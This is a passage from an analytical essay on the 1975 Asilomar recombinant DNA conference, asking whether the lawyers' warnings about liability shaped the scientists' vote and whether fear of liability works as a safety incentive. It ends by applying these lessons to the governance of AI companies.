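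Other parts of the statement do not look stricter than what the panels had proposed. Brown's panel had put all "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers copy random pieces of an organism's DNA, in its highest class of hazard. The published statement allows these experiments with DNA from mammals and birds at the moderate level if researchers use weakened organisms. This comparison is rough because the panel's classes do not correspond exactly to the final levels. For animal viruses, the one clear tightening was the requirement for weakened organisms. The panel made that change itself on Wednesday, though Fredrickson does not say whether it did so before the evening session. Overall, the evidence that the final rules were stricter than the panels' proposals is weak.

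Berg claimed in 2011 that the lawyers made it impossible to leave without giving advice. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because Baltimore had announced on Monday morning that the organizers would present a statement with general guidelines on the last day. The government had paid for the conference and was waiting for the result, and the moratorium needed some kind of ending. The committee would have written something on Wednesday night even if the lawyers had not come. But the lawyers could have influenced whether the participants endorsed it.

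The timing fits the claim that the lawyers' session produced the agreement, since the organizers feared defeat and then won almost everyone's vote. But the organizers had presumably attended the session on Wednesday evening. If the lawyers had visibly won over the audience, it is hard to see why the organizers still expected to lose.

The participants also had other reasons to vote yes. They had to leave by noon, and they wanted to get back to work. Capron recalled standing near the only payphone between sessions and overhearing scientists tell colleagues at home about experiments to start as soon as they returned. Rejecting the statement risked prolonging the moratorium, so even someone who disliked the rules might have preferred them to more delay.

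Many scientists also wanted to keep the government out. This motive is difficult to separate from the lawyers' influence, because Capron had warned them that abusing the chance to regulate themselves would end in disaster, and Dworkin had told them about the Labor Department. But Lederberg was already worrying about legislation on Tuesday, the day before the lawyers' session. Peterson also reports that by 1973 scientists in the field broadly agreed that they would have to accept some government regulation of laboratories to keep the public's confidence.

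A few weeks before the conference, Berg had learned that Stanford was seeking a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method of copying genes. Matthew Cobb, interviewed for the podcast, says Berg was furious, because a reporter who found out could have presented the whole meeting as a scheme to make scientists rich. Hardly anyone else at the conference knew, so the patent cannot explain the vote, but Berg's worry about it may help explain why he was so determined to have one clear result by noon.

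A less flattering explanation is that people were afraid to dissent. Grace reports that Henry Bourne, who wrote a book on the discovery of recombinant DNA, inferred this from what Cohen and Boyer said. Bourne suggests the atmosphere was so unpleasant that participants did not speak or vote as they believed. Cohen and Boyer both disliked the process, but Cohen objected loudly and voted no, so dissent was at least possible. Still, Bourne's claim fits Dworkin's description of people who had lived, eaten and argued together for three days and badly needed to agree.

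Watson's vote counts against the view that fear of liability decided the matter. On Tuesday he had called for an end to the moratorium without the sort of restrictions that Novick's panel wanted. Berg remembered the lawyers challenging Watson directly with the possible closure of his laboratory, but Watson voted no the next day. One stubborn man's vote does not prove much, and fear of lawsuits could even be a reason to vote against written rules, since a plaintiff might use them in court.

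The foreign scientists' votes are harder to reconcile with the idea that the lawyers' session produced the agreement. About 50 of the participants came from abroad, and the lawyers had described American law. A biologist in Edinburgh or Moscow had nothing to fear from a California jury or a Labor Department inspector. Yet of the five known opponents, only Kourilsky worked outside the United States, so almost all the foreigners must have voted yes or abstained. Brenner, who did as much as anyone to bring the meeting to a decision, worked in England.

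The session probably made some of the Americans more willing to endorse the statement, as Krimsky thought, and it may have made the drafters more anxious to produce something they could defend. But the foreigners' votes suggest that the statement would have passed without the session, perhaps with more people voting against it.

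## Is fear of liability a sound basis for restraint?

One of the four lawyers recalled in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that the job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if "some Frankenstein bug" escaped and did harm. Even if that warning did little to change the vote, it might still be a good way to make research safer.

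The argument for relying on fear of liability is that researchers who may have to pay for harm will take more care. They also know their own experiments better than outsiders do, so they can choose better precautions than a legislature could. The threat of liability should therefore produce good safety rules without legislation. The idea was attractive in 1975 because nobody had measured the hazards, and Congress might have been slow to change a statute once somebody did.

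### Paying for harm

People probably take more care when they may have to pay, but how much more depends on what they expect to lose. To use invented figures, suppose a safety cabinet costs $5,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the accident would do $10 million of harm. On average the cabinet prevents $9,000 of harm, so it is worth buying. But if the laboratory has only $1 million to lose, and the injured people would win in court half the time, the cabinet saves the laboratory only $450. A laboratory that cared only about lawsuits would not buy it. The gap between the harm done and what the laboratory could lose is widest for the disasters that worried the biologists most, such as an epidemic, because no university could have paid for the harm.

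The threat of liability also has to reach the people doing the experiments. *DNA and the Congressional Prerogatives* (English, 1978) quotes a writer who spent 95 days in a recombinant DNA laboratory after the NIH guidelines came out. About half the researchers followed the rules fastidiously, and among the younger ones it seemed "almost chic not to know" them. A visiting student, asked what containment the rules required for his disease-causing bacteria, replied, "Damned if I know." He had not been at Asilomar, and he may have assumed that someone else would have to deal with any lawsuit.

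Fear of lawsuits can also make people less open. The moratorium letter would have helped a future plaintiff, so a cautious lawyer might have advised the signers not to publish it. If other scientists learned from Asilomar mainly to worry about being sued, they would have a reason to keep quiet about the next danger they noticed.

Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, objected on moral grounds because he thought his colleagues had responded to the lawyers only out of concern about lawsuits. In a passage from Sheldon Krimsky's history that Grace reprints in *The Asilomar Conference*, Sinsheimer says that if an experiment gives somebody cancer, "the point isn't that you're going to pay them a million dollars".

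The motive for a precaution doesn't matter as long as the risk of a lawsuit rises and falls with the risk to people. A technician is then equally safe whether the professor bought the cabinet out of kindness or out of fear. In Sinsheimer's example, however, the two risks don't move together. Cancer is so hard to trace to a laboratory that scientists can almost ignore it unless they worry about the patient as well as lawsuits.

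### Judging the precautions

Scientists had a strong claim to understand the hazards best. Peterson notes that NIH had far more expertise in the field than any other federal agency. William McGill, president of Columbia University, argued that the only way to settle questions of safety was for "our best scientific minds" to analyze experimental results.

But people are poor judges of their own experiments. Grace writes that Paul Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists thought their own work was safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who had raised the first alarm in 1971, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake.

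The experts were also guessing. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, estimated in 1976 that if 1,000 investigators worked in laboratories at the lowest level of containment, about 30 billion experimental organisms would escape each year. His estimate for the second-highest level was 30,000. English reports that Curtiss then changed his mind about what such organisms could do. In 1977 he wrote to the director of NIH that he had concluded, with some pain, that putting foreign DNA into certain weakened hosts posed no danger to anyone, except in very special circumstances.

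Curtiss's reversal is a good argument for leaving the rules to people who can revise them quickly. A later discovery is an argument against doing so. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, and colleagues re-examined the weakened bacteria on which biological containment depended and found that the contents of broken wild *E. coli* could keep the disabled strains alive. The earlier scientists had therefore overestimated one of their main precautions, though fortunately they had also overestimated the danger.

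Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not have settled how much risk to accept. Berger thought elected representatives should decide this, as they already do when they set limits on air pollution knowing that some people will die even if everyone obeys them. He also said that biologists get used to working with dangerous organisms and may accept risks that the public would refuse. Berger was not neutral, since he had helped write the New York attorney general's report on the research. But he was right that knowing how large a risk is does not entitle scientists to decide whether people living nearby should bear it.

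### What followed the vote

Any fear that the lawyers caused at the conference did not keep the NIH advisory committee strict for even six months. In the summer of 1975, the committee drafted guidelines to replace the provisional statement. Some of its more cautious members were absent, and many scientists thought the draft weakened what the conference had agreed. Berg objected, 48 biologists meeting at Cold Spring Harbor signed a letter of protest, and the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* reported the dispute. This criticism from colleagues, much of it public, led the committee to tighten the draft in December, and NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976.

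Harold Green and Alexander Capron had predicted that government and the public would insist on a say, and they were soon proved right. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the two most hazardous classes of experiment that NIH allowed. After a citizens' committee studied the matter, the council let the work go ahead in February 1977 under an ordinance stricter than the NIH guidelines. Among other things, it required laboratories to check whether their bacteria were surviving in their staff. Maryland made the guidelines binding on every researcher in the state. The New York legislature passed a licensing bill, but the governor vetoed it after universities and scientists lobbied against it.

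In Congress, members introduced twelve bills in 1977. Only two received serious attention:

| Bill | Who would have been in charge | Maximum fine per violation |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1217, sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy | A new federal commission of eleven members | $10,000 |
| H.R. 7897 | Local biohazards committees under the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare | $5,000 |

Both bills would have required laboratories to hold federal licenses. English suggested that if Congress provided no remedy, an injured person could arguably sue under *Rylands v. Fletcher*. That 1868 British decision makes people liable when something dangerous escapes from their land, even if they were not negligent. None of the twelve bills became law, so Congress never made researchers strictly liable for this work.

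Scientists did much to stall the bills in Congress. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 delegates to the June 1977 Gordon Conference, the annual meeting that had produced the first public warning four years earlier, wrote to Congress against Kennedy's bill. David Baltimore said that if the lobbying failed, American science might fall "under the fist of orthodoxy". Kennedy withdrew support for his bill that year, citing new evidence that the research was less novel than people had feared. Berg later gave a more cynical explanation: he thought Congress lost interest because of the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech and its first stock sale. The founding might have mattered, but Genentech did not sell shares to the public until 1980, well after the bills had stalled.

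Much less of what Dworkin warned about came true, though he had only said what might happen. The Secretary of Labor did not take over the rules, and in 1985 OSHA decided that its existing standards were enough. The early lawsuits were of a kind that does not depend on anyone having been hurt. Science for the People sued NIH for issuing the guidelines without first studying their effect on the environment, and Fredrickson mentions attempts to get injunctions against the research.

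A case closer to Dworkin's warning came decades later. Becky McClain, a molecular biologist at Pfizer, alleged that an engineered virus in a company laboratory in Connecticut had made her ill. In 2010 a jury awarded her about $1.37 million for retaliation after she complained about safety, but the judge had already dismissed her claim over the illness.

The rarity of such cases does not show that fear of liability worked. Berg wrote in 2004 that nobody had documented any hazard to public health from recombinant DNA, and most biologists now think there was little danger to begin with. Careless laboratories might therefore have had almost the same record. The episode does show that workable rules can appear without a statute. But NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke them, and Congress was openly considering something harsher, so lawsuits should not get the credit.

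### Why companies complied

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, but as far as Berg and Baltimore could tell, those companies followed them more carefully than the universities did. Many people had expected the companies to ignore them. Berg told Grace that the companies had factories and laboratories in the middle of towns, and that the neighbors would have picketed and closed them down if word got out that they were avoiding the rules. The companies could also afford better facilities than a university. Baltimore also mentioned the threat of bad publicity and respect for the experts who had written the rules.

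Companies also had a legal reason to follow the NIH guidelines. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare from 1977, had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve a product made with recombinant DNA only if the company had followed the guidelines in developing it. A company that hoped to sell insulin made by bacteria therefore had little choice but to follow them. Peterson presents this as a way of extending the guidelines' reach. It was probably a stronger incentive than the chance of a lawsuit, because a company could be fairly sure that the agency would check, whereas an injured neighbor might never discover the source of an infection.

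Liability may still have played some part. A company that ignored well-known safety rules would have had a weak defense against a claim of negligence, and its lawyers would have known this. But neither Berg nor Baltimore gave liability as a main reason.

### Dworkin's verdict

By 1978 Dworkin thought the conference was a poor model for governing science. He compared it to a New England town meeting, in which the leading citizens propose and everyone else ratifies. He wrote that the scientists' decision might make sense scientifically, but that the only policy constraints they understood were "the twin terrors of personal liability and external control". In his view, they treated ethics with "tolerant disregard" and raised no other policy questions.

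Dworkin also thought that scientists should not write their own rules, even if they did it honestly, because people could always say they had put their own interests first, and no one could disprove it. Barkstrom (1986) was harsher about their motives. In a passage from *Recombinant DNA and the Regulation of Biotechnology* that Grace quotes, he calls "fear of and contempt for government involvement" a prime mover of the scientists' self-regulation.

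Dworkin's most serious complaint was that nobody at the conference asked whether the research should take place at all. He did not blame the participants much for this, because by February 1975 the technique existed and everyone was excited about it, so the question would have been pointless. He concluded that society needed some institution that could act earlier, though he did not say what it would look like. Better liability law would not have met this need, because a damages suit comes after an injury, and a court that awards compensation for one accident does not decide whether the whole line of research is worth pursuing.

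He still praised the organizers. They had paused their own work, told the public about the problem and invited the press, and he doubted that any of them had benefited. He also approved of their including foreign scientists, which he thought would make other countries more likely to go slowly too. He thought the conference was worthwhile if only because it had shown that people in a position to decide could restrain themselves and consider ends other than their own.

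Dworkin's verdict is somewhat ironic, since he had done more than anyone to instill the first of the twin terrors. But his article is consistent with his talk. He had told the scientists about the legal consequences they might face, but he never claimed that fear would make them wise.

### AI companies and their lawyers

People have looked to Asilomar for lessons about AI for at least a decade. Grace's 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, listed legal liability among eleven factors that seemed to have mattered at the conference. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which also works on such dangers, named a set of AI principles after Asilomar. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* treats the conference as a precedent for guiding a technology before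 it changes society.

Work published around the fiftieth anniversary is more divided. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos opened the 2025 anniversary meeting by describing three rival accounts of the 1975 conference: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape oversight. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) notes that people often cite the conference as proof that science can regulate itself. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut thinks such self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has bred distrust in the long run. If he is right, AI companies that write their own rules should not expect the public's trust to last.

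Berg wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should work with the public as early as possible to decide how to regulate a new technology, because once corporate scientists dominate the research "it will simply be too late". Companies already dominate research on the most capable AI systems.

They also know far more about liability than the biologists did. Dworkin's talk frightened people because it was news to them. AI companies employ lawyers and expect to be sued, so an evening talk on negligence would not shock them. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides they blame on ChatGPT, and authors and newspapers have sued it for copyright infringement. This contrast and what follows from it are inferences and do not come from Grace's study.

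Liability could still make AI companies more careful, but only through the money they expect to lose. In some ways this should be easier than it was with bacteria. Chatbot conversations leave a written record, so a plaintiff can often show what the chatbot wrote, though proving that the words caused a suicide or a crime is still hard. AI companies also have much more money to pay damages than a biochemistry professor does.

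But the size of the possible harm matters as much here as in the safety cabinet example. Liability gives a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars good reason to avoid a thousand injuries. But the company has no more to lose in court from a catastrophe that costs ten times its value than from one that just bankrupts it. The people doing the work may feel even less pressure, since their employer would usually pay, whereas the scientists at Asilomar thought they might have to pay damages themselves.

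The incentive to keep quiet may also be stronger now than it was for the biologists, who published their fears before most of them had thought about lawsuits. An AI researcher who writes a memo about a dangerous model can expect a plaintiff's lawyer to ask for it one day, and the company's own lawyers will know this. A law that required companies to report such dangers would deal with the problem more directly than larger damages, which might only make companies more careful about what they write down.
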